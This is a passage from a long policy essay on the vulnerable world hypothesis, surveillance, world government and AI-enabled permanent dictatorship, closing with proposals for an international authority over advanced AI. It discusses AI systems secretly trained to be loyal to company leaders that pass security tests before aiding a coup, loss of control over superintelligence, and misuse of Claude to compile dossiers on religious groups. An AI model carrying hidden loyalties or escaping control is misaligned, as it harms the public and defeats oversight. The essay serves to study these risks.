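The trade-off is easier to see with symbols. Let *v* be the yearly chance of a sudden disaster that the standby system would prevent, and *D* the harm it would do. Let *t* be the extra yearly chance that someone uses the system to set up a tyranny, and *T* the harm of that. Building early is worthwhile only if

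*vD* > *tT*

If *v* is 0.1 percent and *t* is 0.5 percent, the disaster has to be more than five times as bad as the tyranny. That may be true of human extinction, but it is much less plausible for a disaster at Bostrom's own threshold if the tyranny might last forever. Nobody has good estimates of *v* or *t*. The worry about acting too late applies to both, since a population that waits for clear evidence of a tyrant before it limits the system may also wait too long.

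Bostrom accepts that it might be prudent to start with narrower measures. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous organisms. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. These measures would address only some of the dangers he describes, but they are easier to reverse and don't require watching the whole population.

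### Are small groups becoming more dangerous?

Hanson answered a draft of the paper within days in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He said he had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs, planes or computers were letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage, as many people in the technology industry believed. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had found that assault rifles and nuclear bombs were about equal per dollar on an index of theoretical lethality. The heavier weapons also need large support teams.

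The record of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo supports this scepticism. Bostrom names it as a group that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. It had trained scientists and a great deal of money, but evidently still found it hard to kill on a vast scale. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed fewer than 20 people.

But past trends are weaker evidence about a sudden discovery. The physicist Michael Nielsen gives a good example in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). Admiral William Leahy, the wartime chief of staff of the American armed forces, had taught physics and chemistry and said, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. He would have found no reason to think otherwise in the history of explosives. Hanson's point should make anyone think a Type 1 weapon is less likely to appear soon, but it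 can't show that such a weapon is impossible.

Nielsen calls such weapons "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap, simple and immensely destructive instructions that authorities could hardly control. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide normally puts fires out. But burning magnesium is hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so one intense spark with a little added oxygen might set the whole landscape alight. Nobody would suspect the danger until chemists understood it, and by then the fire would be easy to start. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but his point does not depend on this particular planet.

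It also argues that something this easy could be possible even though it has never happened by accident. Nature tries combinations more or less at random, and billions of years are enough to try only a tiny fraction of them, but someone who understands the science can go directly to the dangerous ones.

Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under the present order. He observes that most people who work on advanced technology assume something like this without arguing for it. Neither hypothesis is testable in the usual sense, because both are about all possible future technologies. Inventing a recipe for ruin would in principle disprove the friendly one, but civilisation might not survive long afterwards. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal.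 Nielsen is right that the friendly view needs an argument too, though it has the advantage that accepting it doesn't require anyone to give up their privacy.

Hanson's other objection is to Bostrom's method. He fears that extreme, unlikely scenarios lead to bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For every imagined disaster that calls for more governance, someone could imagine another that calls for less, and weighing them against each other would be very hard. He wants researchers to look for unfamiliar dangers of strong governance as hard as Bostrom looked for unfamiliar benefits. The criticism is fair, because Bostrom's paper deliberately examines one side of the question.

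### Would faster research be safer?

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022), the writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a vulnerable world might need more political liberty and faster technological progress, which he calls "Enlightenment values". He suggests that every dangerous technology probably has at least one antidote in the urn. For instance, cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could defeat an engineered virus. Drawing many balls at once makes a danger and its antidote more likely to appear together, and drawing quickly shortens any gap between them.

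The benefit of drawing many at once is real but small. Suppose an urn holds *n* balls, including one danger and one antidote, and researchers draw *k* at a time. The chance that the antidote arrives no later than the danger is

½ + (*k* − 1) / 2(*n* − 1)

With 100 balls drawn one at a time, the chance is 50 percent. Drawing ten at a time raises it only to about 55 percent. Drawing faster helps more, because it shortens the wait for an antidote that comes late, but it also brings the danger sooner.

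A bigger difficulty is that an antidote doesn't protect anyone until people have made and distributed it. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it eleven months later, and most of the world waited longer. An attacker needs to release a virus only once, while defenders have to reach billions of people. Faster research can shorten the design work but not necessarily the months of testing and manufacture.

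Part of this dispute is about definitions. If cheap vaccines would stop a pathogen in time, the pathogen does not make devastation extremely likely, so it is not a black ball in Bostrom's sense. Tabarrok's examples give reason to expect fewer black balls, but they don't show what to do about one that has no antidote.

Tabarrok is more persuasive when he argues that a global surveillance state might increase the danger. Like Deudney, he stresses that governments have killed many of their own people. The Khmer Rouge killed a larger share of Cambodia's population than Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent. A world state determined to keep its power would have reasons to crush dissent, suppress inventions that might help its opponents, and keep the most powerful weapons for itself. Bostrom himself allows for a world authority that keeps a nuclear arsenal in case a state rearms. Tabarrok overstates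 how certain these outcomes are, since many governments with strong police forces do not murder their citizens. But as with the singleton, Bostrom explains only how a government could become able to protect people, not what would make it willing to do so.

### Could surveillance protect liberty?

Nielsen dislikes the Panopticon but asks whether a different system could suppress catastrophic risks and leave people at least as free as they are now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, some of them mathematical, though he considers a mathematical proof of the whole system impossible. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the American National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. He says Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most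 citizens.

The comparison is less encouraging than it looks because, unlike Apple, a system for catching mass murderers would need the power to arrest people, and nobody could opt out of it by buying another phone. Nielsen also observes that governments have built most surveillance systems in secret, with little outside oversight and no competition. This is a better reason for hope, because it means designers have hardly tried the alternatives.

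Bostrom also discusses an alternative called "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information a particular task required. If five bodies each had a 10 percent chance of agreeing to an abuse, independently of one another, the chance that all five would agree is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. That independence is hard to preserve, because a ruler who could appoint or threaten all five could get them to agree together. Police could also demand permission at gunpoint, even if cryptography stopped officials from reading files without it.

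### Mapping the urn and shrinking the residual

The astronomer Milan Ćirković looked for measures that would not require watching the whole population. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2025), he criticises Bostrom for treating invention as largely random. He proposes that researchers map possible technologies and mark the dangerous branches so that they can be avoided. The map would resemble the "tech trees" in strategy games, which show which inventions lead to which others. He answers the objection that technology is too complicated to map by saying that a car mechanic can find a fault without knowing every part of the engine.

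Dangerous technologies are hard to map before anyone has invented them. On 12 September 1933, Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". The same day, Szilard thought of the chain reaction. A map drawn by the best experts that morning would probably have marked the most dangerous branch of physics as harmless. An accurate map would also show would-be destroyers where to look. Mapping is still worth doing for technologies close to existing ones, where experts can make reasonable forecasts and limit access to the most sensitive parts.

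Ćirković also proposes reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He claims that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He therefore recommends resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising the people they have damaged.

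A novel is poor evidence for how common this is, and the real cases are mixed. Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Cutting the number of would-be destroyers from 8,200 to 820 would be well worth modest sacrifices, but on Bostrom's assumption about how many attackers a weapon would need, it would reduce the Type 1 risk by only about a quarter.

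Ćirković presents both ideas as additions to Bostrom's framework, and accepts that something like the Panopticon might be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough. His most useful point is a warning about what it could do to the people under it. More surveillance may slowly produce a more totalitarian society, which radicalises more people, which then seems to justify more surveillance. If a system misses a fraction *m* of attackers but multiplies their number by *k*, it reduces the number who get through only when

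*km* < 1

A surveillance system that caught 90 percent of attackers would still let through as many as before if it made ten times as many people want to attack. An increase that large seems unlikely where people trust the state to use the system fairly. It is easier to imagine in a country that had the system forced on it from abroad, which Bostrom's argument would require for any state that refused to watch its own citizens.

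## 2008 to 2026: could a world dictatorship become permanent?

Ćirković worried that surveillance would slowly make a society more totalitarian, and Kant and Somin feared that a world state would become a tyranny in other ways. How much these warnings matter depends largely on whether such a tyranny would ever end. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan concluded that a totalitarian world government might last for a thousand years or more.

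Caplan reserves the word "totalitarian" for governments that try to remake human nature, usually with an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. An ordinary dictator mostly wants obedience. By his count, totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. He wanted to know whether their short duration was inherent in the system or a matter of luck.

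### How the earlier regimes ended

Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies after twelve years. Caplan thinks Hitler could have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy, because nobody at home seriously threatened him. This overstates the case a little, since army officers nearly killed Hitler with a bomb in July 1944, but by then Germany was losing the war.

The Soviet Union and China changed from the inside after their worst rulers died in office. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. In China, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands. Caplan thinks the new leaders were simply unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He rejects the common view that these countries changed course because their systems had proved unworkable, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin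 and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

They had lost faith partly because richer and freer countries existed, and senior officials were the most likely to see them. A regime could close its borders, as Albania and North Korea did, but then it could not borrow foreign ideas. Caplan expected such a country to fall so far behind that its neighbours could eventually remove its government at little risk. He called this the totalitarian dilemma. North Korea is an awkward case because the Kim family has ruled since 1948 and passed on power twice, despite bordering a far richer South. Its nuclear weapons also make it dangerous to attack despite its poverty.

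A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. It would have no foreign army to fear, its officials could not visit a happier country, and its economy could stagnate for centuries without falling behind another country's. Caplan therefore considered movement towards world government the most dangerous political development, even if that government began as a democracy.

He wrote in a summary on Econlib (2005) that the great technological danger was "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". He did not think better surveillance of the public would make much difference, because the Soviet Union after Stalin had kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He thought the real threat to such a regime came from secret sceptics inside the party, such as a future Gorbachev. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify them before they rose to the top,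 drugs might make everyone more docile, and longer lives might let a tyrant rule indefinitely.

All this rests on very few cases. Caplan admits that the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it counts as roughly one observation.

### Caplan's thousand-year forecast

Caplan then estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He offered these numbers to make disagreements clearer and did not claim they were precise.

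| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None, given everything he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The 0.1 percent is low almost by definition, since one government can hardly take over the world while the number of independent countries stays the same. The table therefore does not show that a divided world is safe from totalitarianism. It leaves out the world of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which three totalitarian empires are permanently at war. Caplan thought these empires would be more stable than twentieth-century regimes, because none of them would make the others look bad.

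Caplan's estimates also seem inconsistent with the rest of his chapter. If a single world government brings a 25 percent risk and the overall risk is 5 percent, the chance of a single government can be at most 5/25, or 20 percent. Yet he writes that a world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means at least 50 percent, his overall figure should be at least 12.5 percent. He might reconcile the two by saying that a loose union would leave many countries nominally independent, but it's not clear that he meant this.

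He concluded that people should be slow to accept radical remedies, because exaggerated fears of doom could be used to justify a world government, which might turn into a worse disaster. He accepted that a small risk of totalitarianism would be worth taking if humanity really were doomed without decisive action, so his argument does not settle what to do about a danger that is both real and urgent.

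### Government by copies

AI could solve the succession problem without anyone having to screen the party for sceptics. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the most detailed case for this in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), first circulated in October 2022. Lock-in means that an important feature of the future becomes permanent or nearly so. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

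A written constitution cannot cover questions its drafters never considered. Finnveden and his colleagues propose that an institution store an AI system that understands its founders' goals in detail. When a new question arises, the institution can start a fresh copy, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. It can store identical copies worldwide so that no fire or earthquake destroys them all, and use error correction to repair random data damage.

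Experience might still change a system's goals, as it changes people's. The institution could therefore reset its AI officials often to a version it has tested, have other systems supervise them, and decide hard cases by majority vote. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least two out of three go wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 percent

and the chance that at least three out of five do is about 0.001 percent. But voting would not help if every copy had the same fault from the start. Copies of one system are especially likely to share faults, which is why Finnveden and his colleagues suggest giving the voters slightly different backgrounds. As a last resort, the institution could ban philosophy, new technology or any other source of ideas that might unsettle its goals.

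The claim that such an institution could last for millions of years needs several assumptions:

1. Someone builds AI good enough to replace all the people the institution would otherwise depend on.
2. Its builders can reliably give it the goals they intend.
3. Those goals survive everything the AI later learns, or supervisors catch the changes in time.
4. The institution already has uncontested military and economic power.

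The second assumption is that the problem of AI alignment, which remains unsolved, can be solved. Finnveden and his colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version. The AI would not have to be smarter than people, and it could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid competitors. They add that failing to solve the problem would be more likely to leave the world under misaligned AI than to return it to normal human politics.

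Much of the argument depends on the fourth assumption, which describes something like Bostrom's singleton. The paper is about whether a singleton could stay in power, not how likely anyone is to create one. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that one could arise if the major powers strengthened global governance to manage explosive technological change and avoid a race. With no competing states, the constitution those powers agreed on could last for an extremely long time.

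Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* he calls lock-in one of the weakest points of his case. Some scepticism seems reasonable. To have even odds of lasting a million years, an institution needs a yearly chance of failure below about one in 1.4 million, and no test could establish such a rate in advance. Even odds of lasting 1,000 years require only about one in 1,400. A 1,000-year dictatorship would be long enough for Caplan's argument, so the objection to world government does not depend on one lasting a million years.

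Ageing may also matter less than Caplan supposed. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and his colleagues, found that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. Coups, revolts and wars remove many dictators before they die of old age. Stalin and Mao, who died in office, may have been exceptions. A would-be permanent ruler has to deal with disloyal supporters as well as his own death.

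### Ruling without soldiers or informers

Every dictator so far has needed many people to carry out his orders. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 staff and nearly 190,000 informers, or roughly one for every 60 people in the country. Some of the people a dictator relies on can disobey at the critical moment. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building for the hardliners who had seized power, and the coup collapsed within days.

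Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that today's autocracies are limited by how inhumane their human servants are willing to be, and that AI could remove this limit. He describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a vast number of highly capable AI systems working together, and names four ways a government could use it:

- **Autonomous weapons** could defeat foreign armies and follow every citizen at home.
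- **Surveillance** could cover nearly all electronic communication and identify people who disagree with the government even if they never say so openly.
- **Propaganda** could come from a personal AI companion that had studied its user for years.
- **Strategic advice** could help the ruler combine the other three.

The second of these would do much of what Caplan expected brain scans to do. A ruler could use it to look for secret sceptics among his own ministers as easily as among the public.

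Replacing people with copies also changes the odds of a mutiny. If a ruler needs 20 commanders to obey an illegal order and each has an independent 90 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all of them do is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 percent

Twenty copies of one AI system would probably all respond the same way, so the chance would be close to 90 percent. The ruler could also test a copy in a simulated crisis and keep changing the system until it obeyed. Many soldiers in Clark and Sohn's world force might have refused to help a tyrant. An automated force of the same strength would lack that protection unless its designers added it.

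The philosopher Chris Bertram fears that resistance would become impossible too. Opponents of a government have to find each other and make plans, and AI could analyse their conversations as they took place. In *Into the darkness?* (2026), he says people could no longer hide a regime's victims as some did in Nazi Germany, because extra people in a basement would alter the readings from a building's smart devices. He probably overstates how well this would work, since a visiting relative could also change the readings, but a government willing to search innocent households could tolerate many false alarms.

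*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts instead that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. An AI agent can break the law or undermine the regime, and the threat of prison will not deter it. Automation would also leave many citizens redundant and angry. The lack of deterrence is a serious problem for the ruler if alignment fails, but if alignment succeeds, he will not need threats to control his machines. The redundant citizens would have reasons to revolt but less power to do so, because a strike does little harm to an economy that no longer needs the strikers.

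### How a small group could seize power

A dictatorship could also begin inside a democracy. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways very capable AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a state.

A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could secretly train systems to be loyal to them, and the systems might pass every security test before helping with a coup years later. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan, persuade and hack until nobody could stop them. Only the last route requires anything like a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. In the other two, the plotters need only control the systems their own government depends on.

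The proposed safeguards try to put back some of the obstacles that human cooperation used to provide:

- AI developers should train their systems to refuse to help with coups, and enforce the same rule on their own executives.
- Independent experts should audit systems for secret loyalties.
- Developers should share their strongest systems with several independent bodies, so that no faction has them alone.
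- Governments should set rules for their own use of AI, increase oversight of the leading projects and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

These measures seem sensible, but the people best placed to adopt them are often the people they are meant to restrain. Sharing powerful AI also conflicts with keeping dangerous capabilities from Bostrom's would-be destroyers. Giving several courts and legislatures access is much safer than publishing everything, so the conflict is manageable, but it doesn't disappear.

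Amodei wants similar limits. He worries about "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'" of a drone army, and says it is illegitimate for democracies to use mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own people. He ranks the Chinese government as the greatest danger, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including by implication his own. But he also wants the United States and its allies to get far enough ahead in AI to contain autocracies. A coalition that strong would have most of the power he fears, and he relies on its members' own laws and norms to restrain it.

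### What governments already do with AI

Governments of every kind use AI to watch people. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), the Carnegie Endowment found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries, including 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. The index counted anything from city traffic platforms to facial recognition and did not separate lawful from unlawful uses, so the figures measure how widely the tools had spread, not how many governments used them for repression.

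Better evidence on repression comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. Sania, Ziosi and Barez, in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), report that AI has greatly cut the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance. They examined six systems from democracies and autocracies, including an American network of cameras that read car number plates (Bernard, *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, 2026). They also warn of "symbolic safeguards", oversight procedures that nobody really enforces.

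Language models can also take over some of the work of analysts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of them, according to Human Rights in China's monthly report (HRIC, 2026), was a suspected Chinese intelligence operation that used Anthropic's model Claude to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan groups and Falun Gong practitioners. The operators gathered birth dates, immigration dates, social media accounts and floor plans of religious buildings. Anthropic could stop them because they were using its product, but no foreign company would be in a position to monitor an agency that ran its own model.

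None of these systems has made human helpers unnecessary. Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026) describes Chinese surveillance technology working alongside people who monitor their neighbourhoods, both in Xinjiang and during the Covid-19 controls. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) reports two recent Russian cases that also involved older methods. A 15-year-old received 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing "Navalny", the late opposition leader's name, on a bus stop in a district that police were monitoring. A pensioner whom the authorities identified from surveillance footage had his freedom restricted for three years for writing "No to War" on buildings. AI may have played no part in either case. The record so far supports the claim that AI makes repression cheaper, but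 it is much weaker evidence that a ruler could soon do without police.

### Two risks of 0.1 percent

Suppose that separate states run a 0.1 percent risk each year of a catastrophe such as nuclear war. A world government would remove this risk, but each year there would be a 0.1 percent chance that a dictator captured it. Over a century, either risk comes to

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent

so on these figures neither arrangement is safer than the other. What separates them is how long each disaster would last.

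Let *c* be the yearly chance of falling into a disaster and *u* the yearly chance of getting out of it. Over a very long time, falls and escapes balance, so the world spends a fraction *c*/(*c* + *u*) of its time in the disaster. If *c* is 0.1 percent, that fraction depends heavily on how long recovery takes.

| Average time to recover | Yearly chance of recovery | Share of the long run spent in the disaster |
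|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 2% | 5% |
| 200 years | 0.5% | 17% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 50% |
| Never | 0 | 100% |

If dictatorships end after about 50 years and civilisation needs 200 to recover from a nuclear war, world government looks like the better choice. If AI makes a dictatorship permanent, world government looks like the worse choice, because the world would recover from the war but not from the dictatorship. If the catastrophe is human extinction, neither can be undone, and the choice depends on which is worse. Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Many people would disagree, and a mild but permanent dictatorship would surely be better than one like Stalin's.

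The table assumes that the yearly risk of capture never changes. Advocates of world government could reply that the tools that might protect a tyranny could also protect a free constitution. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest an institution that is stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes. If the risk started at 0.1 percent and each year were 2 percent lower than the year before, the total over all future time would be only about

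0.001 / 0.02 = 5 percent

This answer requires the founders to get the design right early, when they know least about it. A government that could make its constitution impossible to overthrow could also make a bad constitution permanent. The early years would therefore be the most dangerous, and rivals outside the government would be especially useful then.

A regime that tried to become permanent would also face serious obstacles. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that it would first have to dominate much of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. Whoever captured a world government would find the first task already done, along with much of the second.

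### Dictatorship in a divided world

Keeping the world divided does not fully protect against a world dictatorship, however. In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than the present order does, because a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could otherwise conquer the rest. Caplan answered in a footnote that modern communications would prevent anyone from keeping such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough to do this. His answer is less reassuring if AI speeds up research, because even a short lead could then give a country a large advantage.

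Amodei adds that a balance of power between countries does not protect the people inside them. Several blocs with equally strong AI might deter each other from war while repressing their own populations, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Ordinary people would have no comparable AI to resist with.

If there were three blocs instead of a world government, each with an independent 0.1 percent yearly risk of capture by a dictator, the chance that at least one would fall over a century is about 26 percent, while the chance that all three would is about 0.09 percent. Dividing the world makes it more likely that some people will live under a dictator but much less likely that everyone will. The remaining free countries could take in refugees and show the dictator's officials a better life, an example that Caplan thought had done much to undermine communism.

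The blocs are not fully independent, because autocracies sell each other the same tools. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute warned in September 2026 that Venezuela was close to adopting Chinese AI for a surveillance system it had built over a decade with Chinese technology, according to SC Media's *Venezuela poised to adopt Chinese AI for surveillance*. A dictator who controlled one bloc might also conquer the others. If he succeeded more than about 37 percent of the time, the three blocs would carry a greater risk of world dictatorship than the single government's 9.5 percent. Below that figure, the blocs would carry a lower risk of dictatorship, though they could still destroy each other in a war.

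## 2023 to 2026: proposals for one international authority over advanced AI

Since 2023 several groups have drafted plans to put the most advanced AI under one international authority. Nearly all the plans would cover only AI and leave states in charge of everything else, so they are closer to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 than to the federalists' world constitutions. They differ mainly on whether the authority should license advanced AI, ban it or build it.

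### The first plans, in 2023

In May 2023, six months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, in which its leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants. The new agency would oversee any project above some level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, demand audits and limit how widely a developer deployed a model. Companies would first follow such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them. They also suggested that governments might merge the leading efforts into one project, or agree on a yearly limit to how fast AI improves.

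OpenAI did not want to stop the development of superintelligence. It thought a ban would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway. But an agency that licenses large projects would also have to find the unlicensed ones. This would be easier than enforcing a ban, because developers who can get a license have less reason to hide. OpenAI also observed that superintelligence becomes cheaper to build each year. Under either policy, that would mean more possible projects to look for.

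In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single facility with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Its member states would forbid anyone else to train a model using more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would order cloud companies to block larger training runs and would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

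The consortium would first try to build systems about as capable as existing ones but provably safe, and only then move slowly to stronger ones. Members would share the benefits, such as new medicines. Staff would undergo strict background checks, work in separate compartments, and be barred from taking similar jobs after they left.

The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) applies the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to computing. If only one body may train large models, anyone else's large training run is a violation, whatever its purpose. But the 1946 plan's consultants wanted to spread atomic plants among many countries as insurance against a seizure, while MAGIC would put the most valuable technology in the world in one place, perhaps Singapore, which could not defend it against a great power. Hausenloy and colleagues also considered a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though they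 expected it to be harder to secure. They set aside the question of whether governments would agree to either arrangement.

Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) put the ban into treaty language. Members would prohibit civilian and military AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. The ban covered possession and use as well as development, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which by outside estimates took about 20 times the limit to train. It also covered human-level AI of any size.

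Each state would enforce the treaty at home, and members would promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency later. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States or China could veto any action against itself. A member could leave on six months' notice, half the warning Baruch hoped for if a state seized an atomic plant. AI developers who already have the chips need far less time to start a training run than a country needs to build a bomb.

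### A ban with two vetoes

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They propose halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

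The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, and would at first be its only members. The Council could make no decision without both. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who were physically present, and smaller runs would need no approval. The Council would appoint the head of a technical body, who could tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency.

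The upper limit is the same as in the 2023 proposals, but it is less strict than it looks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Over two years, the same limit would therefore allow a model that had needed nine times as much. If the trend continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take only 10²² after

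log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

and anyone could then train it without permission. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, follow their careers and place auditors in some organisations.

The Atomic Development Authority would also have had a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. But a state that made a discovery about the bomb still needed mines and factories to use it, while a new AI training method may need only computers that people already own. The research ban is the hardest part of the draft to enforce, and without it the limit on computing power would soon lose much of its effect.

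The United States and China could each stop a training run by refusing to approve it, but their vetoes could also protect secret work. Inspectors could visit a suspected secret site only if the whole Council agreed, so either country could block a surprise inspection of its own laboratories. In the earlier formula, the chance that these inspections would catch either country is therefore zero whenever it objects. Deterrence between the two would then depend on routine monitoring, whistleblowers and spies.

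Enforcement would begin with trade restrictions, visa bans and similar measures. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the computers of a country that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country had joined. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and others could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

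The right to withdraw would therefore be of little use to most countries. The United States or China, however, could withdraw and keep its chips, and the other would face Hamilton's choice between going to war and leaving the breach unpunished. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger safeguard, switches that would let each of the two countries permanently disable the other's chips, but leave it out of the draft.

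They concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to this. They also admit that officials could abuse the monitoring, but they expect power to be even more concentrated without an agreement, because perhaps one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. That comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close and its builders can control it. If they can't control it, the case for the ban has to rest on the danger of extinction.

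### Sharing ownership instead

Bostrom proposed nearly the opposite in 2025, a model he called "open global investment". Companies would keep developing AI under corporate law and closer regulation by their home government, but investors worldwide could buy shares in them. He didn't present this as ideal. Its main attraction is that the institutions it needs already exist, and people abroad who shared in the gains would have less reason to fear or resist the leading company.

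Nick Bostrom, who coined "singleton", was thus recommending an arrangement with no new authority above states. Its weakness is that foreign shareholders have only a legal claim in another country. If an American company built a system that could defeat every rival, a president who took control of it could ignore the foreign shareholders, and probably the American ones too.

Forethought, the research group in Oxford where MacAskill works, has looked for a model between a company and a world monopoly. Rose Hadshar and MacAskill suggested in 2025 that an international AI project could borrow from Intelsat, a consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment. The United States began with about 61 percent of the votes but needed some support from other members for important decisions. Such an arrangement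 is a realistic way to persuade the leading country to share power, but Intelsat is a less encouraging precedent for bringing in its main rival, because the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own satellite organisation in 1971.

In 2026, MacAskill proposed a global convention to govern the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. In another paper that year, he considered how an international project might influence which kinds of AI are developed first.

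### Is there a race to stop?

In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warned in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that if the United States raced to superintelligence, it might lose to China, start a war or lose control of the AI. The first two dangers are familiar from the Cold War, but the third is new because a superintelligent AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, could have aims of its own.

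That third danger changes the arithmetic of an arms race. In the first payoff table, a state that armed against a disarmed rival got 40, and each state got 30 if both held back. Suppose that building superintelligence also carries a probability *x* of a disaster that costs everyone 100. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth

40(1 − *x*) − 100*x* = 40 − 140*x*

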